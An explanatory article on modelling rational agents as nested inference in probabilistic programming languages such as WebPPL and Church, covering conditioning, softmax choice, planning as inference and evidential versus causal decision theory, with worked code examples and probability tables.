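# Rational agents written as nested inference in probabilistic programming languages

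## Programs that sample, condition and contain other inferences

A probabilistic programming language extends an ordinary one with instructions that make random choices and an operation that takes a fact about a program's run and infers which choices probably led to it. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers use such languages to model the world and agents who act in it. They commonly write an agent as a program that infers which action it took, given that things turned out well. The outcome often depends on further reasoning by another player, a predictor, or the agent itself at a later date. The program then has to run that reasoning as a second inference inside the first, which is called nested inference.

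The subject also belongs to decision theory, the study of rational choice. Two nearly identical programs for the same agent can follow different theories of which choices are rational. Explaining why requires a few programming operations and two formulas.

### Three coins

A probabilistic program makes random choices, so its code defines a probability distribution over its runs and over the values it returns. Each run gives one draw from that distribution. The simplest random choice is `flip(0.5)`, which returns true or false with equal probability.

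Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues give a small example in their web textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, which StampyAI reprints in a dataset of writing on AI alignment. Someone tosses three fair coins and reports that exactly two show heads. How probable is it that the first coin is one of the two? In WebPPL, a probabilistic language built on JavaScript, the question looks like this:

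```
var twoHeads = Infer(function() {
  var coin1 = flip(0.5);
  var coin2 = flip(0.5);
  var coin3 = flip(0.5);
  condition(coin1 + coin2 + coin3 === 2);
  return coin1;
});
```

True stands for heads and counts as 1 in a sum. The `condition` line discards every run in which the proposition inside it is false. `Infer` takes the function and returns the distribution of `coin1` over the remaining runs. There are only eight possible runs, so a reader can compute this distribution by hand.

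| Coins | Probability | Heads | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H H H | 1/8 | 3 | no |
| H H T | 1/8 | 2 | yes |
| H T H | 1/8 | 2 | yes |
| T H H | 1/8 | 2 | yes |
| H T T | 1/8 | 1 | no |
| T H T | 1/8 | 1 | no |
| T T H | 1/8 | 1 | no |
| T T T | 1/8 | 0 | no |

Three equally probable runs remain, and the first coin shows heads in two of them, so the probability of heads on that coin is 2/3, up from 1/2 before the report. The textbook formula for conditional probability, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), gives the same answer, since 2/8 divided by 3/8 is 2/3. Conditioning removes runs without changing how the first coin landed in any of them.

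Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Towards Common-Sense Reasoning via Conditional Simulation*, define the operation, which they call QUERY, as a loop. The loop runs the program on a fresh string of random bits and checks the condition against the same string. If the condition holds, the loop outputs the result; otherwise it starts again with new bits. Because the program and the condition share their random bits, the condition can refer to any value the program computed along the way. In one of their examples, the program draws a whole number from 1 to 180, and the condition holds if the number is divisible by 2, 3 and 5. QUERY then returns 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 or 180, each with probability 1/6.

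The loop is rejection sampling, which can be very wasteful. In the divisibility example, it discards 29 runs in 30. Freer and colleagues use it to define what a query means and do not expect anyone to compute queries that way. According to WebPPL's *Inference*, the manual page on `Infer`, the language chooses a method based on the program. It may list every run, as the table does, use rejection sampling, or fall back on one of two families of approximate sampler (sequential Monte Carlo and Markov chain Monte Carlo). All of these methods target the same distribution.

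Church, an older language, calls the operation `query`. Its syntax comes from Lisp, so operators stand before their arguments:

```
(rejection-query
  (define coin1 (if (flip) 1 0))
  (define coin2 (if (flip) 1 0))
  (define coin3 (if (flip) 1 0))
  coin1
  (= (+ coin1 coin2 coin3) 2))
```

This query lists the definitions first, then the expression of interest, then the condition. It returns a single sampled value of `coin1`, so a user has to call it many times to estimate the probability of 2/3, whereas WebPPL's `Infer` returns the distribution as an object.

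The condition matters a good deal to the answer. *Conditioning*, a chapter of the web textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, puts the same three coins under other conditions. If the sum is three, the first coin is certainly heads. If the sum is at least two, four runs survive and the first coin shows heads in three of them, so the probability is 3/4. The chapter also tries coins that land heads only a tenth of the time. "At least two heads" then lifts the first coin from 0.1 to about 0.68. ("Exactly two" would give 2/3 again, whatever the bias, since the three surviving runs stay equally probable.)

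A program can condition on any proposition it can compute, even one that nobody observed or that has no name in the model. A programmer can therefore put an agent's goal where an observation would normally go.

### Weights, averages and stored results

`condition` is all or nothing. The gentler operation is `factor`, which adds a number to the log-weight of a run. Adding 1 multiplies the run's weight by e, about 2.72, and `Infer` rescales all the weights at the end so that they sum to one. Suppose this line replaces the condition in the coin program:

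```
factor(coin1 + coin2 + coin3);
```

Now every run is kept. The all-tails run keeps its original weight, each run with one head weighs 2.7 times as much, and the all-heads run about 20 times as much. The first coin comes out heads with probability e / (1 + e), or 0.73, and all tails still has about a 2% chance. In a shorter example from the textbook that StampyAI reprints, a program draws n from 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability and then runs `factor(n * n)`. The three weights are 1, e and e⁴, so n is 2 with probability 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. Small differences in score become large differences in probability, which will matter once the scores are utilities.

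A condition is the extreme case of a factor. It adds 0 to the log-weight when the proposition is true and minus infinity when it is false. WebPPL's manual page *Conditioning* warns that `condition` and `factor` work only inside an inference; elsewhere they produce an error. This restriction makes sense because a run's weight is meaningful only relative to the weights of other runs.

The same page defines a third operation, `observe(distribution, value)`. Conceptually, it draws from the distribution and then conditions on the draw being equal to the value. Internally, it takes a shortcut, which is essential for continuous quantities. The chance that a draw from a bell curve equals exactly 5 is zero, so a program that kept drawing until it got 5 would never finish.

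`sample` draws a random value from a distribution object. In a sense it undoes `Infer`, which turns a random program into a distribution. `expectation` returns the probability-weighted average of a distribution.

```
var heads = Infer(function() {
  return flip(0.5) + flip(0.5) + flip(0.5);
});
sample(heads);        // 0, 1, 2 or 3
expectation(heads);   // 1.5
expectation(heads, function(n) { return n === 3 ? 8 : 0; });   // 1
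```

The last line averages a payoff instead of the number of heads. A bet that pays 8 for three heads, and nothing otherwise, is worth 1 on average. This average is an expected utility when the payoffs measure how much the agent values each result.

Memoisation is the remaining tool. Each call to a random function makes a new draw, which is wrong for anything that ought to stay put. A model of a tug-of-war tournament in *Conditioning* shows both cases; in WebPPL it would begin like this:

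```
var strength = mem(function(person) { return gaussian(0, 1); });
var lazy = function(person) { return flip(1/3); };
var pull = function(person) {
  return lazy(person) ? strength(person) / 2 : strength(person);
};
```

The first call to `strength('bob')` draws a number from a bell curve, and `mem` stores it. Every later call with the same name returns that number, so Bob is equally strong in every match. Nothing stores the result of `lazy`, so Bob may slack off in one match and pull properly in the next.

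The store lasts for only one run. Each run draws Bob's strength anew, and the spread across runs represents the modeller's uncertainty about Bob. WebPPL's *Other*, a manual page of helper functions, distinguishes `mem` from `cache`. `cache` shares its store across all runs, so it suits only functions without randomness. The page also notes that `mem` does not work correctly on functions that take other functions as inputs, because it compares inputs by converting them to text and all functions convert to the same text.

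### A query inside a query

`Infer` is an ordinary function, so a program can call it anywhere, including inside another `Infer`. *Inference about inference*, a later chapter of *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, introduces the idea with the example of a factory. A machine makes widgets, each represented by a number from 0.2 to 0.8. A tester lets a widget through only if it exceeds some threshold. An observer sees that widgets 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 got through and wants to infer the threshold.

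The chapter first writes the tester as a loop that takes widgets from the machine until one passes. But that loop is exactly rejection sampling, so a query can replace it. Here is the result in WebPPL, with the chapter's numbers:

```
var machine = Categorical({
  vs: [0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8],
  ps: [0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05]
});

var passed = function(threshold) {
  return Infer(function() {
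    var w = sample(machine);
    condition(w > threshold);
    return w;
  });
};

Infer(function() {
  var threshold = categorical({
    vs: [0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7],
    ps: [0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1]
  });
  var output = passed(threshold);
  observe(output, 0.6);
  observe(output, 0.7);
  observe(output, 0.8);
  return threshold;
});
```

The inner query models the reasoning of the tester, who treats the threshold as a fixed number. The outer query models the reasoning of the observer, who is unsure of the threshold and must consider what the tester would let through at each possible value.

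This example can also be worked out by hand. With a threshold of 0.5, only widgets of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 pass, and together they make up 0.35 of what the machine produces. The inner query divides each of their probabilities by 0.35 so that they sum to one. The three observed widgets then have joint probability (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05) / 0.35³, or about 0.023. A lower threshold lets more kinds of widget pass, which makes three large ones in a row less likely. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 are impossible because a widget of 0.6 passed.

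| Threshold | Probability beforehand | Share of widgets that pass | Probability of the three widgets | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.0016 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.0036 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.0233 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the nested queries with one big query changes the answer. Suppose a programmer draws the three widgets directly in the outer program, then conditions on each exceeding the threshold and on their sizes being 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The probability of a 0.5 threshold is then 0.57 instead of 0.91. This is the prior probability, 0.4, rescaled to exclude the two impossible threshold settings, so the observer learns nothing more from the widgets' sizes.

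When a widget fails, the flat program discards the entire run, including the threshold, so it loses many of the runs with strict thresholds. In the nested program, the tester keeps the threshold and takes another widget. Where the programmer puts the boundary of a query therefore affects what the model means.

Nested queries are useful for modelling minds. If a person replaces the tester and the person's goal replaces the threshold, the outer query infers that goal from what the person did.

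### Where the languages came from

From early on, these languages were developed to model minds. Freer and colleagues credit the language Church to a 2008 paper by Noah Goodman, Vikash Mansinghka, Daniel Roy, Keith Bonawitz and Joshua Tenenbaum. The language is named after Alonzo Church, who invented the lambda calculus, a minimal mathematical model of computation. Goodman and Stuhlmüller later introduced WebPPL in *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2014). WebPPL adds random choice and inference to a subset of JavaScript without loops or variable reassignment.

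Psychologists who modelled thought with probabilities used many different formalisms. One model of a mental ability might be a grammar, another a causal network, another a set of logical rules, and these often could not be translated into one another. In *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum look for a formalism limited only by what a computer can carry out. The lambda calculus with random choice meets that standard, because every computable distribution has a program that generates it. They propose that human concepts are functions in something like a probabilistic programming language, which would let people combine concepts freely and use the same knowledge to answer many different questions.

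Some evidence suggests that people's judgements behave this way. A model close to the tug-of-war program predicted how strong people would judge the players in a ping-pong tournament to be. *Conditioning* attributes that work to Gerstenberg and Goodman in 2012, and describes the predictions as very accurate, with few adjustable parameters. Such a fit shows that people's answers track the output of the inference. It doesn't show how the brain arrives at those answers, or that an agent who chooses by inference chooses well. Judging that requires a standard of good choice, and philosophers have two main candidates.

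### Two ways to rank actions

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set out both standards for an agent who makes a single choice. The agent picks an action a, and an outcome o with utility U(o) follows. A hidden state s, some fact about the world that the agent cannot see, may influence the outcome and may also influence the action. In a program, s would be a latent variable, a random choice that the agent does not observe.

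Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by their expected utility conditional on the news that the agent takes them:

Σₒ P(o | a) U(o), where P(o | a) = Σₛ P(o | s, a) P(s | a)

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks them by

Σₒ P(o | do(a)) U(o), where P(o | do(a)) = Σₛ P(o | s, a) P(s)

Here do(a) means that something outside the model sets the action to a, so the action's usual causes keep their prior probabilities. Under each theory, the best action is the one with the highest total.

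The formulas differ only in that EDT uses P(s | a) where CDT uses P(s). These two probabilities can be far apart. Suppose a patient has a cold with probability 0.2 and, independently, a rare lung disease with probability 0.01, and coughs exactly when at least one of them is present. A doctor who hears the patient cough should raise the probability of a cold to about 0.96. If the doctor instead asks the patient to cough, and the patient does, the probability stays at 0.2. The first case is conditioning on the cough, which adds a `condition` line to the code. The second is do(cough), which overwrites the line that computes the cough.

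For most everyday choices CDT and EDT agree, because the agent's action is independent of the hidden state and P(s | a) equals P(s). When they disagree, defenders of CDT argue that an action under my control should not change my beliefs about things it does not cause. Defenders of EDT reply that if I am more likely to act this way in some hidden states than in others, my action is evidence about which state I am in, and it would be strange for a rational agent to ignore evidence. Everitt and colleagues also require the agent's model of the world to give every available action a probability above zero, because conditioning on an event with probability zero is undefined.

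Two old puzzles illustrate the disagreement. The first is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already guessed the agent's choice. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it guessed that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

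In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more inclined to smoke, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. An agent who would enjoy smoking has to decide whether to smoke without knowing whether they have the lesion. Since everyone now knows that smoking does cause lung cancer, Everitt and colleagues prefer a version in which a parasite makes its hosts unwell and also fond of cats, and the agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten.

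## Choosing an action by conditioning on success

The simplest agent programs use random sampling instead of either formula. They draw an action at random, simulate what happens next, and discard every run that misses the goal. The agent's choice is the distribution of actions in the remaining runs. Researchers call this planning as inference. The two standard examples are Tom, who wants pizza, and Sally, who wants a cookie. No hidden state influences what either of them does, so EDT and CDT agree about both.

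### Tom's pizza

Tom is choosing between an Italian restaurant, which serves pizza, and a French one, which doesn't. The textbook that StampyAI reprints first writes Tom as a function called `maxAgent`, which looks up the utility of each meal (10 for pizza, 0 for steak frites) and returns the restaurant with the higher number. Then it replaces the maximisation with a query. Slightly shortened, the code is:

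```
var transition = function(action) {
  return action === 'italian' ? 'pizza' : 'steak frites';
};

Infer(function() {
  var action = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
  condition(transition(action) === 'pizza');
  return action;
});
```

The function `transition` represents Tom's knowledge of the world by mapping each restaurant to a meal. Inside the query, `uniformDraw` picks each restaurant with equal probability. This draw only supplies candidate actions and is not Tom's decision. Its distribution is the action prior. The `condition` line then computes the meal and discards the run unless the meal is pizza. Only the run with the Italian restaurant yields pizza, so the query returns "italian" with probability 1.

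This is the three-coin program with new names. The restaurant replaces the first coin, and pizza replaces the report about heads. But Tom hasn't eaten yet, so he hasn't observed any pizza. He supposes that he got what he wanted and infers what he must have done to get it.

The query also leaves out the utilities, so it can't rank meals other than pizza. If neither restaurant served pizza, `maxAgent` would still return one of them, but every run of the query would fail the condition, so it would return no answer.

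### Sally's cookie

Sally's vending machine has two buttons and is unreliable. Button a gives a bagel nine times in ten and otherwise a cookie; button b does the reverse. *Inference about inference* has the program in Church. In WebPPL, with the same numbers, it becomes:

```
var machine = function(button) {
  var pCookie = (button === 'b') ? 0.9 : 0.1;
  return flip(pCookie) ? 'cookie' : 'bagel';
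};

var chooseAction = function(goal) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var button = uniformDraw(['a', 'b']);
    condition(machine(button) === goal);
    return button;
  });
};

chooseAction('cookie');
```

The goal is now an input, so the same function also works when Sally wants a bagel. `machine` now also makes a random choice. Half of all runs draw b, and 90% of those produce a cookie, so 45% of all runs draw b and produce a cookie. Another 5% draw a and produce a cookie. The condition keeps only these two groups, so Sally presses b, the better button, only 0.45 / 0.50 = 90% of the time.

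The general rule follows from the formula for conditional probability:

P(a | success) = P(a) P(success | a) / P(success)

The denominator is the same for every action, so the agent picks each action with probability proportional to P(a) P(success | a). When the prior is uniform, P(a) is also the same for every action, and the agent picks actions in proportion to how often they succeed. Psychologists call this pattern probability matching.

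Sally's choice depends only on the ratio of the success probabilities. If the buttons gave cookies with probability 0.009 and 0.001, she would still press the better one 90% of the time. If they gave cookies with probability 0.99 and 0.9, she would press the better one 52% of the time, even though the other button fails ten times as often.

*Inference about inference* describes this way of choosing as "soft-max optimal" rather than optimal. A softmax agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(alpha times its expected utility). Since exp(log p) = p, an agent that matches probabilities is a softmax agent with alpha = 1 and log P(success | a) in place of expected utility. The description is true only if the logarithm is used. If a cookie is worth 1 and a bagel 0, the buttons have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a softmax agent with alpha = 1 that uses these values directly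 presses b only 69% of the time. Agents with graded utilities like these need `factor` instead of `condition`.

### Habit, effort and the action prior

The prior doesn't have to be uniform, as it has been so far. Suppose Sally has a strong habit of pressing a, and the program draws a with probability 0.95. The weights are 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for a and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for b, so she presses b only 32% of the time, even though she wants a cookie and knows how the machine works. Button b is nine times as likely to succeed, so she is more likely to press a than b whenever the prior favours a by more than nine to one. An action with a prior of zero never gets chosen, however good it is.

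A prior can also represent effort. In another example from the same chapter, the machine has a single button that Sally can press as many times as she likes. The prior gives one press a probability of 0.7, two presses 0.21 and three presses 0.063. Sally therefore favours two presses over one only if two are more than 3.3 times as likely to produce a cookie.

On the softmax reading, the log of the prior is added to the log of the success probability. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, describe the corresponding trick in reinforcement learning, the field that studies how agents learn from reward. If we add the log of each action's prior to its reward and then give every action the same prior, the agent's behaviour doesn't change. So we can't tell from Sally's behaviour alone whether she avoids a button out of habit or because pressing it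 lowers her reward.

### Demanding more than one success

A programmer who wants a more decisive Sally can repeat the condition:

```
var button = uniformDraw(['a', 'b']);
condition(machine(button) === goal);
condition(machine(button) === goal);
return button;
```

The program draws the button once and presses it twice. Each call to `machine` makes a fresh draw, so both presses have to succeed independently. The weights become 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.1² = 0.01, and Sally presses b with probability 0.81 / 0.82, or 0.988. (If `machine` were memoised, the extra line would change nothing.)

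Conditioning on n successes makes the probability of an action proportional to P(a) P(success | a)ⁿ, so n plays the role of alpha in a softmax. Because the prior P(a) appears only once, a large enough n will outweigh any habit in the prior, as long as the prior gives the better action a nonzero probability.

| Successes required | P(b), uniform prior | P(b), habit of pressing a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
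| 1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.97 |

The programmer can also get the same numbers by running the original query, using its output as the action prior for the next run, and repeating the process. Solway and Botvinick (2012), in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, propose that the brain does something similar when it deliberates. They prove that the repetition converges on the best course of action even if the agent starts with a bias towards a worse one.

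### Turning utility into a chance of success

Sally either gets a cookie or doesn't. Many decisions have outcomes that are better or worse by degrees, and a trick from the 1980s fits these into the same form. In 1988 Cooper, in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, wanted to solve decision problems with algorithms that could only compute probabilities. Cooper replaced the decision with a random variable, gave it an arbitrary prior, and added a true-or-false variable whose probability of being true is the utility v, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

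P(success | outcome) = (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

In Cooper's example, the agent has seen a piece of evidence that makes some hidden condition 62% likely. It may help to picture a doctor with a test result and two treatments. Action 1 is worth 4 if the condition is present and −1 if it is absent; action 2 is worth −3 and 7. The lowest value is −3 and the range is 10, so the four utilities become success probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 1. As a WebPPL query:

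```
Infer(function() {
  var present = flip(0.62);
  var action = uniformDraw([1, 2]);
  var v = (action === 1) ? (present ? 4 : -1) : (present ? -3 : 7);
  condition(flip((v + 3) / 10));
  return action;
});
```

Averaged over the hidden condition, action 1 succeeds with probability 0.51 and action 2 with probability 0.38. Undoing the rescaling recovers action 1's expected utility, 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1. Because the rescaling is linear, rescaling the utilities and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging first and then rescaling. The action most likely to succeed therefore also has the highest expected utility.

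Converting rewards to success probabilities preserves the ranking of actions, but how often the agent chooses each action depends on the scale. Solway and Botvinick simulate a rat with two levers, one giving food worth 2 and the other food worth 1. They map rewards to probabilities with 0.5 × (r / r_max + 1), which gives 1.00 and 0.75. The rat then chooses the better lever with probability 0.57 after one round of conditioning, 0.64 after two and 0.70 after three. With Cooper's formula, and no food as the worst outcome, the success probabilities would be 1 and 0.5, and the rat would choose the better lever with probability 0.67 after one round. Both scales describe the same preferences, so the behavior of an agent that samples its action depends partly on the programmer's arbitrary choice of scale. Cooper avoided this problem by computing each action's success probability separately and choosing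 the action with the highest, which also makes the prior over actions irrelevant.

### From single choices to plans

Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, applied the idea to sequences of actions. The actions are hidden variables with priors, and the planner computes their distribution given that the agent reaches its goal within a set number of steps. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that this method requires fixing the number of steps in advance, and that the most probable sequence of actions may not be the one with the highest expected reward.

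They solve this by making the length of the episode random as well. An episode lasts T steps with probability (1 − γ)γᵀ, where γ is a discount factor below 1, and a single yes-or-no reward arrives at the end. The probability of receiving that reward equals (1 − γ) times the expected discounted return, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning. Maximising the probability of reward is therefore equivalent to maximising expected return.

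To solve it, Toussaint and Storkey start from a policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation), assume that the reward arrived, and update the policy. One update replaces the policy with the inferred distribution over actions, which is the repeated conditioning described above. Another, the greedy update, chooses the action most likely to lead to reward. They use the greedy update in their experiments because it converges faster. In a maze of 100 by 100 squares, it found the same routes as standard planning methods wherever the agent was likely to go.

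Repeating the conditioning matters more for a plan than for a single choice. Karwowski and Douglas imagine a runner choosing between a ridge and a forest path. On the ridge, one later turn leads to certain success and the other into a chasm; the forest path succeeds with probability 3/4 whichever way the runner turns. If the prior over turns is uniform, the ridge succeeds only half the time, so conditioning on success makes the runner choose the forest with probability 0.6. This is a mistake, because the same conditioning also makes the runner always take the safe turn on the ridge. Using the result as the new prior gradually corrects the mistake, raising the probability of taking the ridge from 0.40 to 0.47 and then to 0.54. Karwowski and Douglas prove that each round does at least as well as the one before, and that the process converges to an optimal policy if the original prior gives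 every action some chance. In a world without randomness, k rounds are equivalent to multiplying the rewards by k.

In *Planning as inference*, Botvinick and Toussaint (2012) presented the approach to cognitive scientists as a theory of how brains might plan. They acknowledged that most of the work was still theoretical and needed distinctive predictions to test. Solway and Botvinick offer one such prediction, that an agent that assumes it will be rewarded changes its beliefs about the world as well as about its action. In one of their simulations, a lever delivers the better food with probability 0.05, but the model's estimate is 0.08 by the end of deliberation. They connect this to an experiment in which people who picked their own lottery ticket were more confident of winning than people who were handed one. The fit is suggestive, though there are other explanations for that confidence.

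### Should an agent match probabilities?

Sally gets her cookie 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time by matching, but would get it 90% of the time if she always pressed b. She already knows what the buttons do, so she doesn't need to press a occasionally to learn. A rational agent would press b every time, so it seems wrong to call the query a model of rational choice.

A comment in the source of the textbook that StampyAI reprints suggests returning the most probable action instead of the distribution, which in WebPPL means adding `.MAP().val` to the call. With a uniform prior, this always gives the best action. With Sally's habit as the prior, it gives `a`, the wrong button, because a strong habit can make an action the most probable given success even when another action is more likely to succeed. A programmer who wants an optimal agent therefore needs a uniform prior, many rounds of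 conditioning, or Cooper's method of trying each action in turn.

Another reply is that the program is meant to describe people, who don't always choose the best option. The textbook gives this as its main reason for using softmax agents. Solway and Botvinick cite an experiment in which monkeys chose between two offers of juice. They always took the much better offer, but their choices became more variable as the offers came closer in value. This supports some kind of graded noise, but not matching in particular, and Solway and Botvinick reproduce the pattern with noisy valuations and a decision threshold. The textbook acknowledges that random noise is a poor model of systematic failures, such as a man who smokes every day while trying to quit.

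Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, instead interprets the randomness as uncertainty about which policy the agent prefers. Tolpin infers a distribution over entire policies, each of which fixes one action for every situation. This makes sense for an agent that is unsure what it wants, but it doesn't help with Sally, who wants a cookie and knows the odds.

I find the descriptive reply the most convincing for matching as it stands, because the noise is useful to anyone watching Sally.

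### Working backwards from the button to the goal

Suppose an observer sees Sally press b and wants to know what she was after. The observer can put her whole decision inside another query:

```
Infer(function() {
  var goal = uniformDraw(['bagel', 'cookie']);
  observe(chooseAction(goal), 'b');
  return goal;
});
```

This is the widget program again, with Sally in place of the tester and her goal in place of the threshold. She presses b with probability 0.9 if she wants a cookie and 0.1 if she wants a bagel, so after seeing her press b, the observer assigns probability 0.9 to her wanting a cookie. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that people understand one another this way, by inverting a model of approximately rational planning. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman) uses the same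 approach to infer people's preferences from their choices.

The options Sally passed up are also evidence of what she wants. In a variant from *Inference about inference*, button b is broken and gives a bagel or a cookie with equal probability, but pressing it still suggests that she wants a cookie. She presses b with probability 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 if she wants a cookie, but only 0.5 / 1.4 = 0.36 if she wants a bagel, because a is much more likely to give her one. The observer's probability that she wants a cookie is therefore 0.70. If both buttons gave a cookie 90% of the time, the observer would learn nothing from her choice about what she wants.

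Suppose Sally uses the original machine again, keeps the same goal throughout, and presses b, b and then a. If the inner query always returned the best button, neither goal could produce that sequence, so the observer's query would reject every run. With matching, the sequence has probability 0.081 if she wants a cookie and 0.009 if she wants a bagel. The observer still assigns probability 0.9 to her wanting a cookie and treats the last press as a slip.

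The observer also needs to get Sally's action prior right. If she presses b out of habit, with a prior of 0.95, she will often press it even when she wants a bagel, so seeing her press b once raises the probability that she wants a cookie only from 0.5 to 0.59.

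## Softmax choice and where the expected value is taken

Cooper's rescaling lets a query handle outcomes that are better or worse by degrees, but the programmer's choice of scale determines how decisive the agent is. The softmax agent, the standard agent in the textbook that StampyAI reprints, has a separate parameter for decisiveness called alpha. Its code puts one query inside another. Deleting the inner query changes the agent's attitude to risk, even though that query looks redundant.

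### Tom's two restaurants

Tom now cares about the quality of his meal, and both restaurants have good and bad nights. A bad meal has a utility of −10, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8.

| Restaurant | Bad | Good | Spectacular | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| French | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5.3 |

Slightly adapted, the textbook's agent is:

```
var meal = function(restaurant) {
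  var chances = { italian: [0.2, 0.6, 0.2], french: [0.05, 0.9, 0.05] };
  return categorical({ vs: ['bad', 'good', 'spectacular'], ps: chances[restaurant] });
};
var utility = function(m) {
  var table = { bad: -10, good: 6, spectacular: 8 };
  return table[m];
};

var softmaxAgent = function(alpha) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var restaurant = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
    var eu = expectation(Infer(function() {
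      return utility(meal(restaurant));
    }));
    factor(alpha * eu);
    return restaurant;
  });
};
```

The outer query draws a restaurant. The inner query then simulates meals at that restaurant. It contains no condition, so it returns the plain distribution of utilities, which `expectation` averages. Finally, `factor` adds alpha times that average to the log-weight of the run. The probability of choosing action a is therefore

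C(a) = exp(α EU(a)) / Σ_b exp(α EU(b))

where EU(a) is the expected utility of a and the sum runs over all available actions. With alpha = 1, the weights are exp(3.2) = 24.5 for the Italian restaurant and exp(5.3) = 200.3 for the French one, so Tom goes to the French restaurant 89% of the time. With alpha = 0, both weights are 1 and he tosses a coin. As alpha goes to infinity, the probability of the French restaurant goes to 1.

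Softmax choice depends only on differences in utility. Franke and Degen point out in *The softmax function* that the odds between two options are exp(α × the difference in their utilities). Adding 5 to every utility changes nothing, while doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling α. A value of α therefore means little unless the unit of utility is fixed.

With the utilities fixed, a modeller can estimate alpha from behaviour. The online tutorial *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models* puts this agent inside another query, which draws alpha from the range 0 to 5 and conditions on about forty dinners, three of them Italian. An alpha of about 1.2 fits those choices best.

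### Deleting the inner query

The outer query already averages over every random choice in the program. So why not draw a single meal and score it directly?

```
Infer(function() {
  var restaurant = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
  factor(alpha * utility(meal(restaurant)));
  return restaurant;
});
```

This flat program runs without error, and it prefers the other restaurant. Each restaurant now appears in three kinds of run, one for each quality of meal, and its weight is the sum over those runs, E[exp(αU)]. With alpha = 1:

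| Restaurant | Bad | Good | Spectacular | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.2 × 0.00005 ≈ 0 | 0.6 × 403 = 242 | 0.2 × 2,981 = 596 | 838 |
| French | 0.05 × 0.00005 ≈ 0 | 0.9 × 403 = 363 | 0.05 × 2,981 = 149 | 512 |

In the flat program, Tom goes to the Italian restaurant 838 / 1,350 = 62% of the time. This program exponentiates each utility before averaging, whereas the nested one averages the utilities first. A spectacular meal's utility is only 2 higher than a good one's, but its run weighs 7.4 times as much. A bad meal's utility is 16 lower than a good one's, but this only reduces the weight of its own run to almost nothing. If a bad meal had a utility of −1,000, the flat program would still choose the Italian restaurant 62% of the time, whereas the nested one would almost never choose it.

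The real restaurants are no luckier than before, so the flat Tom's dinners are worth 4.0 on average. Tossing a coin would give him 4.25. Raising alpha makes matters worse:

| Alpha | French, nested program | French, flat program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| limit as alpha grows | 1 | 0.20 |

At very high alpha, only the spectacular meals carry any weight, so the flat program becomes a query that conditions on a spectacular meal. It then matches probabilities, as Sally did, and picks the restaurants in the ratio 0.2 to 0.05. It picks the French restaurant more often only when alpha is below about 0.35, and then at most 52% of the time. No positive alpha would make it fit the forty dinners.

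A program without the inner query can still rank the options correctly. Cooper's method also scores a single sampled outcome, but its success probability increases linearly with utility, so averaging preserves the ranking. On Tom's numbers, the success probabilities are 0.85 for French and 0.73 for Italian. Exponentiating the utility of each sampled outcome can change the ranking, but only when payoffs take more than two values. Tolpin's example is a choice between two bets that each pay 1 or nothing. If a bet pays with probability r, its flat weight is 1 + (e − 1)r, which rises with r. The better bet is therefore still more likely to be chosen, although the choice probabilities differ from those of the nested program.

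### Lucky transitions

Every step of a plan can have a random outcome. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives each step of an episode a true-or-false "optimality" variable, which is true with probability exp(reward). This requires rewards of zero or below, which the modeller can arrange by subtracting a constant. Conditioning on all these variables being true weights an episode by its ordinary probability times exp(total reward), as in the flat program but with more steps.

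If the world contains no chance, the method works well. Otherwise, working backwards from the last step gives the value Q of taking action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and V(s′) is its value. Levine warns that one very good possible outcome can dominate this formula even when terrible outcomes are more likely. For Tom, it values the Italian restaurant at log 838 = 6.7 and the French one at log 512 = 6.2.

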